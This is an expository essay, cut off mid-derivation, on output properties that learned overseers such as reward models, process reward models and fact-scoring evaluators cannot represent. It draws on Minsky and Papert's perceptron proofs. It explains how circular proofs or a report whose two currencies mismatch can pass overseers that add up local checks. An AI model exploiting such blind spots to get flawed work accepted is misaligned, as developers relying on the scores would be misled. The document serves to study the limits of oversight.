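# Output properties that learned AI overseers cannot represent

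## Overseers, output properties and what it means to represent one

A learned overseer is a trained model that scores, accepts or rejects another model's output. AI developers use overseers to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, pick the best of several candidate answers, filter training data and grade benchmarks, largely because people cannot read that much text. Every overseer is a machine of limited size, and a given kind of machine may be unable to answer certain questions about a text once the text is long enough. Researchers mainly suspect this of questions about the whole text, such as whether its argument is coherent or whether page 40 contradicts page 2. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved an early result of this kind in 1969, about simple pattern recognisers that had to judge whether a drawn figure was connected. Current work concerns transformers, the networks behind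 today's language models.

### A proof that goes round in a circle

Suppose a model submits a ten-step proof whose last step is the theorem. Step 1 follows from the premise, and each later step follows from the one before it, except that step 3 is derived from step 9 when it should be derived from step 2. Each inference is valid by itself, including the one from step 9 to step 3. But steps 3 to 9 depend on each other in a circle, and nothing outside the circle supports them. The proof therefore shows only that these seven statements are either all true or all false.

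Now draw a dot for each statement and an arrow from each statement to whatever uses it:

```
premise → 1 → 2
3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8 → 9 → 10
9 → 3
```

"The theorem follows from the premise" now means that the arrows lead from the premise to step 10. Checking for such a path is called reachability in computer science, and here the check fails because the path from the premise stops at step 2. "The argument is circular" now means that the arrows contain a cycle. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), a paper on training models with a formal verifier, uses the path test to find the part of a response that supports its answer. The procedure starts at the conclusion and follows the arrows backward, collecting every statement the conclusion depends on. Anything left over, such as steps 1 and 2 above, may be correct but does not support the conclusion.

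Formal logic rules out circular arguments. Each line of a formal derivation is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so, as *DAG-Math* (2025) explains, the dependency arrows can only run forward. This holds even in a proof by contradiction, where the assumption that the theorem is false opens a side branch that closes when the contradiction appears. Under this rule, a reader who saw step 3 cite step 9 would immediately know it was an error. Ordinary mathematical writing allows such forward references, and they are often harmless. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, points out that a calculation in an appendix may support a theorem in the main text. Step 3's citation of step 9 makes the argument circular only if step 9 leads back to step 3, and checking this requires following the arrows.

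The drawing leaves out that most steps combine several earlier facts. Plain arrows don't show whether a conclusion needs both A and B or follows from either one alone. *From Sorry to QED* (2026) therefore uses arrows that start from a set of statements. Deciding whether a theorem follows is still at least as hard as reachability, because proofs with one premise per step are a special case.

Models sometimes write circular proofs. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts grade model-written proofs of 272 university-level problems. In one proof, OpenAI's o3-deep-research tried to show that a map φ fixes every rational number q, but a single sentence used φ(q) = q to derive φ(q) = q. In another, on a combinatorial identity, the same model reasoned circularly for several paragraphs before assuming what it had to prove.

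An overseer neither rewards nor blocks a property that it does not compute, whether a developer trains a model on the overseer's scores or releases whatever the overseer accepts. The sound proof and the circular one get the same score, so training does not favor the sound one.

### What goes in and what comes out

Nearly all current overseers are transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the machinery. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer every position scores the other positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions hold. This operation is attention. A small network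 then transforms each position separately, and the next layer begins. In the language models now in use, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. After the last layer the machine takes one vector, typically the one at the final token, and turns it into a verdict:

p = σ(w · xₙ + b), accept if p ≥ ½

Here xₙ is that final vector, w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The verdict can depend only on information that has reached xₙ.

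The standard reward model is almost exactly this formula without the squeeze. It takes in a prompt x and a complete response y and returns one number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write this number as r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩, the inner product of a learned vector u and h, the internal vector for the prompt and response. Training on pairs of responses pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the other.

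A process reward model reads a problem and the solution steps so far, and returns a score for each step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a marker follows every step and the model computes the score at that marker from the preceding text alone. The score estimates the chance that a solution beginning with those steps will reach the right answer. To get training labels, developers let a model finish the solution several times from the same point (16 times in the data Li and colleagues used) and count the successes.

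The step scores must then be combined into a judgment of the whole solution. Li and colleagues average them, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies them for some models and takes the lowest for others. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest rule, running the verifier on every prefix of the solution and accepting only if every run returns yes. None of these rules changes the model's input at each step. When the model scores step 3 of the circular proof, its input does not yet include step 9. It can mark step 3 down for citing something not yet established, but it will then also mark down legitimate forward references. Or it can let step 3 pass and mark down step 9, which completes the circle.

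A developer can also ask a language model whether a response is good and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score, a variant that Razin and colleagues mention. Some newer models, called "decision models", take a text and a typed question and return probabilities without generating any text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 of them. All the overseers described so far are one-pass overseers, meaning that they give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning.

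A reasoning overseer writes intermediate tokens before its verdict. Each new token joins the input and all the layers run again, so the overseer does more sequential computation than one pass through its layers allows. Some process reward models also work this way. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one that writes a rationale before its verdict on each step.

Evaluators of factual accuracy first split a text into separate claims. FActScore, from 2023, extracts atomic facts, which are statements that each carry one piece of information. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), its extraction method suits only biographies, while a successor, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and takes surrounding sentences into account. The evaluator then compares each fact with an outside source such as Wikipedia and outputs a proportion, which *FactCorrector* (2026) defines as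 the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts.

### Local and global properties

An output property is a yes-or-no function of an output, such as "this proof has no circular step" or "this report never contradicts itself". A fragment is a stretch of consecutive text no longer than a limit fixed in advance. A property is local if every violation shows within a single fragment, as with "no line of this calculation contains an arithmetic error". A property is global if it can fail even when every fragment looks acceptable.

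Freedom from circularity is a global property. For any fragment size k, a circular argument can have a ring of more than k steps. Any k steps of that ring leave out at least one member, so they form one or more chains, which could equally well come from a sound proof. A checker that sees only k steps therefore cannot detect the flaw, even if it may pick them from anywhere in the text. Some circular arguments do fit in a fragment, like the sentence about rational numbers above, but the property would be local only if all of its violations fit.

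A non-local flaw is an error that one can see only by comparing or chaining together distant parts of an output. Comparing takes less work than chaining. A reader can recognize a contradiction between page 2 and page 40 from just two sentences, though a report of a thousand sentences has 499,500 pairs to search. A circular argument can run through any number of sentences, so no fixed number is always enough to reveal it.

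### Why the claims concern growing length

An overseer can represent a property if some setting of its fixed-size weights lets it compute the property correctly for inputs of every length.

"Some setting" means the question is only whether good weights exist. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) calls this expressivity and distinguishes it from trainability, which is whether a training procedure could efficiently find such weights from examples. Expressivity is necessary for trainability but not sufficient.

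The definition says "every length" because otherwise no property would be impossible to represent. A table can answer any finite set of questions. If each step of a ten-step proof cites either the premise or one other step, there are 10¹⁰ possible patterns of citation, and a large enough memory could hold the right verdict for each. Transformers can imitate such tables. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) collects results showing that, for inputs of bounded length, some transformer can memorise the behaviour of any Turing machine, the textbook model of a general-purpose computer, using only a short written chain of reasoning. But the citation table grows to about 10²⁶ entries at twenty steps and 10²⁰⁰ at a hundred, so it soon becomes too large to build.

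An impossibility result therefore shows that every machine of a given kind gets some input wrong. Enlarging the machine can fix the known errors, but others remain among longer inputs. The result alone doesn't establish the length at which errors begin or how common they are. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real transformers have a maximum input length, 256,000 tokens for example, and that theorists treat length as unbounded because the abstraction is useful, much as they do for finite automata. Theorists also often let numerical precision grow slowly with input length, so the "fixed" machine of the theorems gains some precision on longer inputs, while real hardware does not. Judging a working overseer requires measuring whether the shortcuts that fit into its actual weights fail before inputs reach its maximum length.

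### Four reasons for a miss

When an overseer passes the circular proof, one of four things may have gone wrong, and they call for different repairs.

There may be no setting of the weights that lets a machine of this kind detect rings of every length. If so, more examples of circular proofs will not remove the limit, and the developer has to change the kind of machine, for instance by letting it write out its reasoning. "Not representable" therefore always means not representable by a stated kind of overseer.

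An overseer may also fail to represent a property because training does not find the weights that would represent it, even though they exist. The usual example is parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with experiments on small transformers and large language models. Several of the theories predict that transformers cannot compute parity, while others predict that they can. The small transformers failed to fit even their training data, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign of an optimisation obstacle rather than a limit on what the network can express. Across tasks, predictions of "hard" held up much better than predictions of "easy". A prediction of "easy" usually rests on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, and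 training may not find them.

A third possibility is that the overseer could reach the right verdict with more reasoning than it had room for. Subramanian had Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, pick the better response in each pair from a benchmark called JudgeBench. It was right 65.6% of the time when it answered at once and 84.0% when it could first write up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In 63% of the reasoned cases the test harness had to force a verdict, so a higher token limit might have helped further. However, the gain does not show that a one-pass model of this size is incapable of the task. Two one-pass decision models of about the same size and from the same base family scored 72.3% and 68.3% solely because of different training recipes, so better training could supply some of the accuracy that seemed to require more reasoning.

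Finally, the deciding fact may not be in the text. Suppose step 6 of a proof appeals to a theorem in a monograph, and the theorem has a condition that the proof never mentions. The proof reads the same whether or not the appeal is legitimate, so an overseer that doesn't already know the theorem needs the monograph to check it, however carefully it reads. It is easy to confuse a missing fact like this with a lack of reasoning. Subramanian found that a reference answer from a stronger model raised a one-pass, four-billion-parameter judge's score on JudgeBench from 66.6% to 88.0%. On general knowledge questions, the reference may well have supplied facts the judge lacked, but on mathematics problems, where the question already determines the answer, it only saved the judge from having to compute it.

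## Minsky and Papert's proof that connectedness cannot be judged from weighted local evidence

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine of the late 1950s, suited the study of representation because theorists already understood its training. If some setting of its weights makes the right distinction, the training procedure eventually finds one. Minsky and Papert (1967) observed in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons hardly touched the remaining question of which distinctions have such a setting. The paper was the forerunner of their 1969 book, and its main example is whether a drawn figure is all in one piece.

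### Partial tests, weights and a threshold

A drawing is a set X of filled squares on a grid R, and Minsky and Papert call the squares points. A partial test φ depends on some of the points and returns 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each result by a weight α, adds everything up and compares the total with a threshold θ:

accept X if Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

The designer may use any number of tests and any weights. Without a further limit, this machine could decide any property, because a single test could examine the whole drawing and return the answer. Minsky and Papert therefore limit which points each test can depend on. If each test can depend on at most k points, the order of a property is the smallest k for which some weighted sum of tests decides it. They also consider a diameter-limited machine, in which a test may depend on many points if they all lie within a region of diameter D, where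 D is small compared with the drawing.

Convexity has order at most 3. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For every pair of points p and q, take a test that returns 1 if p and q are filled and the point midway between them is empty. The figure is convex exactly when every test returns 0, so the machine can give each test a weight of 1 and accept when the total is below 1. Accepting below a threshold instead of above it only flips the signs. Every violation shows in three points, even though convexity seems like a fact about the overall shape. The three points may be far apart, just as a statement on page 2 of a document may contradict one on page 40. A grid of 100 by 100 points has about 50 million pairs to test.

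In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) begin with a strict machine, which rejects a figure as soon as one test fails, and show that it cannot judge connectedness if each test depends on at most k points. Two long parallel bars with a single row of more than k empty squares between them form a figure in two pieces, so at least one test must fail. That test ignores at least one square in the gap. Filling that square joins the bars into one piece, but the test still fails, so the machine wrongly rejects the figure.

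A weighted sum is more forgiving than this, because other tests can outvote the one that fails. Ruling it out takes a different argument.

### The four pictures

Take three long horizontal bars. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one, which gives four pictures:

```
      X₀₀                 X₁₀                 X₀₁                 X₁₁
┌──────────────┐    ───────────────┐    ┌───────────────    ────────────────
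│              │                   │    │
└──────────────┘    ┌──────────────┘    └──────────────┐    ┌──────────────┐
                    │                                  │    │              │
────────────────    └───────────────    ───────────────┘    └──────────────┘
  two pieces           one piece           one piece          two pieces
```

In X₀₀ both strokes go up and the bottom bar is disconnected. Moving the left stroke down gives X₁₀, a single line that runs through all three bars. Moving the right stroke down gives X₀₁, which is also a single line. If both strokes go down, the top bar is disconnected.

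Now make the bars several times longer than D, so that no test can depend on both ends. Write s for the machine's total on X₀₀. Moving the left stroke affects only the tests near the left end, and it changes their contribution by some amount a. Moving the right stroke changes the contribution of the tests near the right end by some amount b. The change a is the same wherever the right stroke is, because the tests near the left end have no access to the right end. The four totals are therefore:

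X₀₀: s
X₁₀: s + a
X₀₁: s + b
X₁₁: s + a + b

Rejecting X₀₀ requires s ≤ θ. Accepting X₁₀ requires s + a > θ, so a must be positive. Accepting X₀₁ requires s + b > θ. Because a is positive, s + a + b is also above θ, so the machine also accepts X₁₁, which is in two pieces. For example, if the threshold is 10 and the first three totals are 8, 11 and 12, the fourth must be 15.

As Minsky and Papert note, this proof does not involve learning or probability. It also allows each test to compute anything about its own region, so the limitation comes from adding the results. Whether moving the left stroke down joins the figure or breaks it depends on where the right stroke is, but the move changes the sum by the same amount in both cases. Present-day evaluators that average separate scores for steps or facts have the same form.

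The argument shows that the machine cannot recognize even the property "exactly one point is filled". If it rejects a blank drawing and accepts two drawings that each have one filled point, with the two points far apart, it must also accept the drawing with both points filled.

Diameter-limited machines can still do some tasks that look harder than judging connectedness. One can recognise a triangle by counting 1 for every corner, adding a very large penalty for any loose line end or other irregularity, and accepting the figure if the total is below 4. This works because a closed figure with straight sides and fewer than four corners must be a triangle, though the machine also accepts a blank page. Minsky and Papert warn that such low-order recognition is often a trick that doesn't generalise. For example, the rectangle recogniser built the same way cannot distinguish squares from other rectangles.

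### Tests that may depend on distant points

Removing the distance limit makes "exactly one point" easy to test. More generally, we can accept only figures with exactly M filled points by adding 2M − 1 for each filled point and subtracting 2 for each pair of filled points. The total for a figure with N filled points is M² − (N − M)², which reaches M² only when N = M. The property has order 2. It took Minsky and Papert much more work to show that connectedness still cannot be judged from tests on a few points, even well-chosen distant ones.

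Minsky and Papert first simplify the tests by writing each one as a weighted sum of masks, which are tests that return 1 when every point in a chosen set is filled. A test on k points needs only masks on k or fewer points. For example, if points p and q have value 1 when filled and 0 when empty, the test "p is filled and q is empty" equals p − pq, a mask on one point minus a mask on two.

They then use symmetry. Suppose that some machine decides the property, and that certain rearrangements of the points never change the right answer. The machine must then also be right about every rearranged version of a drawing. If the drawing has the property, the machine's total is above the threshold for every rearrangement, so the average of these totals is too. If the drawing lacks the property, none of the totals is above the threshold, so the average isn't either. A machine that computes this average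 therefore also decides the property. Its tests depend on no more points than before, and any two tests that a rearrangement turns into each other have equal weights. So if a machine of order k exists, a symmetric one of the same order does too, and they only need to show that no symmetric machine works. According to *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009), this averaging remained essentially the only method for such problems for forty years.

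The method also applies to parity, which is whether the number of filled points is odd. Parity doesn't depend on which points are filled, so any rearrangement is allowed and all masks on j points get the same weight. In a figure with N filled points, the number of these masks that return 1 is the number of ways to choose j points out of N, which is a polynomial of degree j in N. The machine's total is therefore a polynomial in N of degree at most k. Let |R| be the number of points on the grid. For every N from 0 to |R|, the total must be above the threshold if N is odd and not above it if N is even. This requires |R| crossings, and a polynomial of degree k crosses a level at most k times, so at least one test must depend on every point of the grid.

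The size of the weights is also a problem. Minsky and Papert show that a machine built from masks needs every mask to decide parity. If its totals for odd and even inputs must differ by at least 2, the average weight on masks of j points must exceed 2^j in magnitude. With 100 points, the largest weight is above 10³⁰.

### One in a box

To prove their result about connectedness, Minsky and Papert first consider m separate boxes of 4m² points each. They prove that the property of having at least one filled point in every box has order at least m.

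Rearranging the points within a box never changes the answer, so a symmetric machine's total depends only on the numbers x₁, …, x_m of filled points in the boxes. It is a polynomial in those numbers of degree at most k, and it must exceed the threshold exactly when none of them is zero. Now let a single number t control all the boxes by setting

xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))²

and let t run through 0, 1, 2, …, 2m. When t is odd, it equals 2i − 1 for one of the boxes, which is then empty. When t is even, no box is empty. The boxes are large enough to hold all these values, since the largest is (2m − 1)². The right answer therefore alternates 2m times as t increases. Substituting the squares at most doubles the degree, so the total is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k. It follows that 2k ≥ 2m, and k is at least m.

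The proof extends this result to connectedness using a grid of 2m + 1 rows with 4m² squares each. The odd-numbered rows are completely filled, and each square in the even-numbered rows can be filled or empty. The filled squares are connected exactly when every even-numbered row contains at least one filled square, which is the one-in-a-box property. A machine that decides connectedness must therefore decide one-in-a-box on these drawings. Fixing some of its inputs as filled or empty cannot raise its order, so connectedness also has order at least m. Since m can be any number, no fixed order is enough.

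The smallest failure is easy to check by hand. Use three connecting rows with only four squares in each:

```
one piece              two pieces

■ ■ ■ ■                ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■   4 filled     ■ ■ ■ □   3 filled
■ ■ ■ ■                ■ ■ ■ ■
■ □ □ □   1 filled     ■ ■ ■ □   3 filled
■ ■ ■ ■                ■ ■ ■ ■
■ □ □ □   1 filled     □ □ □ □   0 filled
■ ■ ■ ■                ■ ■ ■ ■
```

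The answer stays the same if one rearranges the squares within a connecting row or swaps two connecting rows. A symmetric machine of order 2 therefore has only three different weights, which apply to three counts:

| Count in the connecting rows | 4, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Filled points | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs in the same row | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| Pairs in different rows | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 |

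The two drawings have the same counts and therefore the same totals, so the machine classifies them the same way. By the averaging argument, every other machine of order 2 must also misclassify at least one drawing of this kind.

With three squares in each connecting row, order 2 is enough. The machine can accept when the number of pairs of filled points in different rows exceeds a quarter of the square of the number of filled points. If one row is empty, the number of pairs can at most equal that quarter. If no row is empty and none holds more than three points, it always exceeds it. But rows with 4, 1 and 1 filled points give 9 pairs, which only equals 36/4, so the rule fails once each row has four squares.

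Minsky and Papert improved their estimates of how fast the order grows. David Huffman had suggested drawing a switching circuit that is connected exactly when an even number of its switches are on, so that a machine that computes connectedness could also compute parity. But the circuit grows exponentially with the number of switches, so the argument gives only a logarithmic lower bound. The one-in-a-box argument shows that the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points, and a note added in proof raises this to the square root. On a grid whose opposite edges are joined, like the surface of a ring, the order is proportional to the number of points. For a 100 by 100 grid of this kind, Minsky and Papert say that individual tests must depend on many hundreds of points, so calling them local makes little sense.

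Parity and connectedness are hard for different reasons. *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, Vilfan's 1972 MIT thesis, studied machines that do their arithmetic in a finite number system. In a system where 1 + 1 = 0, parity has order 1, because adding up the points gives the answer. Connectedness still has unbounded order in finite number systems.

### Unexpectedly easy and unexpectedly hard properties

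Another count comes close to connectedness. For figures made of squares joined along their edges,

pieces − holes = filled squares − adjacent pairs + full 2×2 blocks

A ring of eight squares around an empty centre has eight adjacent pairs and no full block, so the right-hand side is 0, which matches one piece minus one hole. Each term is a sum of masks on at most four points, so a machine of order 4 can decide whether pieces minus holes is below 2, even though the number of pieces and the number of holes each depend on the whole drawing.

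Minsky and Papert put this result more strongly, stating that "the figure is in one piece or contains a hole" has order 2. That cannot be right as worded. If one isolated filled square is fixed in a corner, no other figure on the grid can make the whole drawing a single piece. The property then reduces to "contains a hole", which they themselves say has unbounded order. The result still holds for a threshold on the number of pieces minus the number of holes. This is a different property, since a ring with three loose squares beside it contains a hole, but its pieces minus holes come to 3.

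Vilfan considered a device that slides a k × k window over a drawing and counts how often each possible pattern appears in the window. The only topological properties that can be computed from these counts are functions of the number of pieces minus the number of holes. This difference is 1 for all four pictures above, so no rule applied to the counts can separate every connected figure from every disconnected one.

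If a drawing has no holes, however, the number of pieces minus the number of holes equals the number of pieces, and a machine of bounded order can decide connectedness. Doroudi (2025), in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, points out that this half of the result is less well known and surprised Minsky and Papert. The limit therefore depends on which inputs the machine must handle, and a guarantee about those inputs can remove it.

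By contrast, the AND/OR theorem shows that two easy properties can combine into a hard one. Suppose the points are split into three equal parts, A, B and C. "More filled points in A than in C" has order 1, because it can be judged by weighting the points of A by 1 and those of C by −1, then comparing the total with 0. "More in B than in C" has order 1 for the same reason. But the order of the property that both hold grows without limit as the grid grows. Adding the two totals would let a big lead in A make up for a shortfall in B.

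Averaging again turns the machine into a polynomial, now in the numbers of filled points in A, B and C. Minsky and Papert show that if one fixed order were enough for every size of grid, there would be a nonzero polynomial f(a, b), where a is A's lead over C and b is B's lead over C, that is never negative when both leads are positive and never positive otherwise. For fixed b, the highest power of a determines the sign of f when a is far from zero in either direction. If that power is even, f has the same sign at both extremes, but for positive b it has to go from negative to positive. If the power is odd, f has opposite signs at the two extremes, but for negative b it can't be positive at either. In both cases the leading coefficient has to be zero, which contradicts its being the leading one.

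By contrast, "exactly one of the two holds" has order at most 2, because a machine can multiply the two totals and check the sign of the product. So a combination of criteria can have a much higher order than the criteria themselves, depending on how one combines them.

Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, amended the original proof and obtained a stronger result. Minsky and Papert had shown that the order (called "threshold degree" in this literature) grows, but not how fast. O'Donnell and Servedio later found a rate slightly below the logarithm of the number of points n, and *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* raised it to the square root of n with a different pair of properties. Sherstov (2009), in *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials*, then settled the worst case by showing that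 some pairs of order-1 properties have a conjunction whose order is proportional to n, the highest possible order apart from a constant factor. A machine for such a conjunction also needs exponentially many masks.

### Deciding connectedness with two pointers

The same question is easy for a machine that works one step at a time. To compute parity, the machine goes through the points and flips a single bit of memory at each filled one. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert give an algorithm that remembers just two positions. It assumes that the figure has ordinary closed outlines and doesn't touch the edge of the grid.

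1. Move i through the grid in a fixed order, column by column, until it reaches the first filled point.
2. Keep moving i. Whenever it passes from an empty point to a filled one, put j at the same place.
3. Walk j along the outline of the figure at that place.
4. If j reaches a point that comes before i in the order, go back to step 2.
5. If j returns to i without reaching an earlier point, stop: the figure is in more than one piece.
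6. If i gets to the end of the grid, stop: the figure is in one piece.

The outline where i enters the figure may be the outer edge of a piece that the scan has already met, or the edge of a hole, which the scan must have crossed to get into the hole. In both cases, j finds an earlier point on the outline. If the outline is the outer edge of a new piece, j goes all the way round without finding one.

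The algorithm looks at each point at most a few times. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, each position takes 20 bits, so storing two positions brings the memory to little more than 40 bits. Minsky and Papert believed that no algorithm could use less but had no proof. The algorithm can move j along the outline because it chooses each test by the result of the last one, whereas the perceptron fixes all the tests in its weighted sum in advance. Language models that write out intermediate reasoning can also compute serially in this way.

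### What they did not prove, and how people read the book

Minsky and Papert's theorems cover machines with one layer of limited tests and one weighted sum. Minsky and Papert also looked at machines built by the physicist Augusto Gamba, in which each test is a weighted sum over all the points, followed by a threshold. Two of the hard cases become easy for these machines. For parity, one unit fires when more than 0 points are filled, another when more than 1 are filled, and so on, and the machine adds their outputs with alternating signs. The result is 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one, and this takes only about as many units as there are points. For the AND/OR example, a separate unit checks each condition and the output requires both.

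Minsky and Papert still expected connectedness to be out of practical reach for these machines. They conjectured that the number of units needed would approach the number of closed curves one can draw on the grid. They said they could not prove this because each unit already depends on all the points, which makes order useless as a measure, and because they could not carry the averaging argument through the inner thresholds. In the book, they called it an "important research problem" to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgment that the extension [to many layers] is sterile".

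O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was wrong as a forecast, since today's language models have many layers. But Minsky and Papert labelled it an intuition and asked others to test it, and none of their theorems depends on it.

The theory of multi-layer machines developed slowly, and Wang (2000), in *On Connectedness*, reported that there was still no general result. He noted that on a grid of fixed size, a perceptron can work as a lookup table of connected figures, but the table is exponentially large. The useful questions for a network with several layers are therefore how many units it needs and how long it must train. Wang replaced the single pass with a network of oscillators, in which neighbours on the same figure synchronise while a shared inhibitor pushes separate figures out of step. If the inhibitor fires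 once per cycle, the drawing is in one piece. On a 30 by 30 grid, the network distinguished a picture of a cup from the written word "cup", whose three letters are separate pieces.

Many people nevertheless took the book's proof of serious limits on one-layer perceptrons as proof that neural networks in general had failed. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retells the story as a version of Snow White in which neural networks and computer programs are sisters competing for military research money. The jealous sister sends Minsky and Papert, the huntsmen, to kill her rival, but they bring back a pig's heart.

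Papert admits some hostility, partly because he thought practical perceptron projects were wasting money and research effort. He denies that the aim was to kill anything, and points out that more than half the book describes surprising things that perceptrons can do. He thinks people misread the book because they were used to asking whether a mechanism is good in general, while he and Minsky had asked which tasks it is good for. For example, a small one-layer machine can tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

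He was also sceptical of the multi-layer networks that had revived the field by then. One had learned to tell whether two binary inputs differ, which no one-layer network can do if each of its tests depends on a single input. It needed 2,232 rounds of training. Papert and Minsky warned that such demonstrations used toy problems and that the networks would scale very badly. Later networks scaled far beyond what the two men expected, but the theorems about weighted sums of limited tests still hold for any machine of that form.

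## Overseers that add up separate checks of steps or facts

Many evaluators in use today keep part of the perceptron's design. They split an output into facts or steps, use a language model to score each piece, and combine the scores by a mean, a product or a minimum. Each check can be far more sophisticated than a test on a few squares. This doesn't remove the limit unless the checks also depend on more of the output, because the four-picture proof holds even when each test can compute anything about its own region.

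### From facts to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the standard formula for fact-by-fact evaluation. Suppose a text y contains the facts a₁, …, aₙ, and let v(aᵢ) be 1 if a source such as Wikipedia supports aᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

f(y) = (1/n) Σ v(aᵢ)

A biography of 40 facts, 30 of which Wikipedia supports, scores 0.75. Every fact counts equally.

If a developer accepts texts with f(y) ≥ θ, multiplying by n and moving everything to one side gives the rule

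accept if Σ (v(aᵢ) − θ) ≥ 0

This is a weighted sum in which each supported fact adds 1 − θ and each unsupported fact subtracts θ. Dividing by the number of facts makes no difference. The terms are local tests if each fact comes from a single fragment of the text and the checker is given only that fact and the outside source.

An extractor that reads the whole text can break the first condition. It might find the currency on page 1 and turn "the total was 40 million" into "the total was 40 million euros", and the check on that fact would then depend on two distant parts of the text. In practice, extractors lose much of this context. *VeriFact* (2025) examined 451 facts that an existing tool had extracted from model answers. Some facts lacked a condition or the other half of a comparison, and the tool had also left out how sentences were related in time or by cause.

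### From steps to a score

For a process reward model, let r₁, …, r_T be the scores of the T steps, each between 0 and 1. Developers mainly use four rules to combine them:

| Rule | Score of the solution | Accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/T) Σ rₜ | Σ (rₜ − θ) > 0 |
| Product | r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T | Σ log rₜ > log θ |
| Minimum | lowest rₜ | fewer than 1 step has rₜ ≤ θ |
| Last step | r_T | r_T > θ |

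The first three rules amount to adding up one term per step. The minimum is Minsky and Papert's strict machine, which rejects as soon as one test fails.

When a solution has one fatal error, its overall score depends heavily on the rule used to combine the step scores. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the mean is 0.87, the product 0.06 and the minimum 0.1. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, average yes-or-no labels on a scale of ten, so a ten-step solution with one bad step still gets 9. A companion score in the same paper subtracts more when the first error comes earlier, because early mistakes tend to spoil later steps. The product penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, but forty give only 0.13. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) noted this slight penalty but still found the product marginally better than the minimum. The geometric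 mean removes the penalty by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of steps. It came out best or nearly best of five rules in *Grounding the Score* (2026), which tested models that reason about images.

These sums are sums of local tests only if each step's score depends on a bounded fragment of the solution. A standard process reward model doesn't meet that condition. It reads the problem and every earlier step before scoring the current one, so its score for the last step can depend on the whole solution. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct or incorrect given everything before it. Under its axioms, a solution reaches the right answer exactly when every step is correct. The minimum of perfect step scores would then always give the right verdict, but only because judging one step may require checking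 it against the entire text so far.

The score still can't depend on later steps. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, give the example of a proof by induction in which the hypothesis in step 2 can be judged only from the derivation in steps 3 and 4. They had the model score each solution a second time with the steps in reverse order, and trained a small network to blend the two scores. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step, the average F1 score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 24.6 to 30.2, an increase of 23%. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at recognising flawless ones. The paper's headline gain of 37.7% is instead the average of the relative gains in twelve settings, several of which started from very low scores.

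Scoring from left to right is less limiting when the task is to accept or reject a whole solution, since the model can mark down the later of two conflicting steps. The last-step rule relies entirely on this. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), it beat both the minimum and the product, though earlier work had favoured the minimum. The paper attributes the difference to its training labels, which estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Even a model that uses the minimum may in effect judge the whole solution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that existing models often give their lowest score to the step containing the final answer. *PRISM* (2026) gives the final answer priority by design. Its verifier keeps the score below 0.3 if it judges the final answer wrong and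 at 0.5 or more if it judges the answer right, and the share of correct steps only moves the score within those ranges.

### A report in two currencies

A financial report opens with a header specifying that all amounts are in euros, or that all are in dollars. Forty pages later, a table uses one currency or the other. The company publishes accounts in both, so neither choice is wrong by itself, but the report is right only if the two places match:

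| | Table in euros | Table in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Header in euros | right | wrong |
| Header in dollars | wrong | right |

Suppose an evaluator scores the header and the table separately. Let h€ and h$ be the header's two possible scores, t€ and t$ the table's, and c the total for the rest of the report. To accept both right versions, the evaluator needs

c + h€ + t€ > θ and c + h$ + t$ > θ

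To reject both wrong versions, it needs

c + h€ + t$ ≤ θ and c + h$ + t€ ≤ θ

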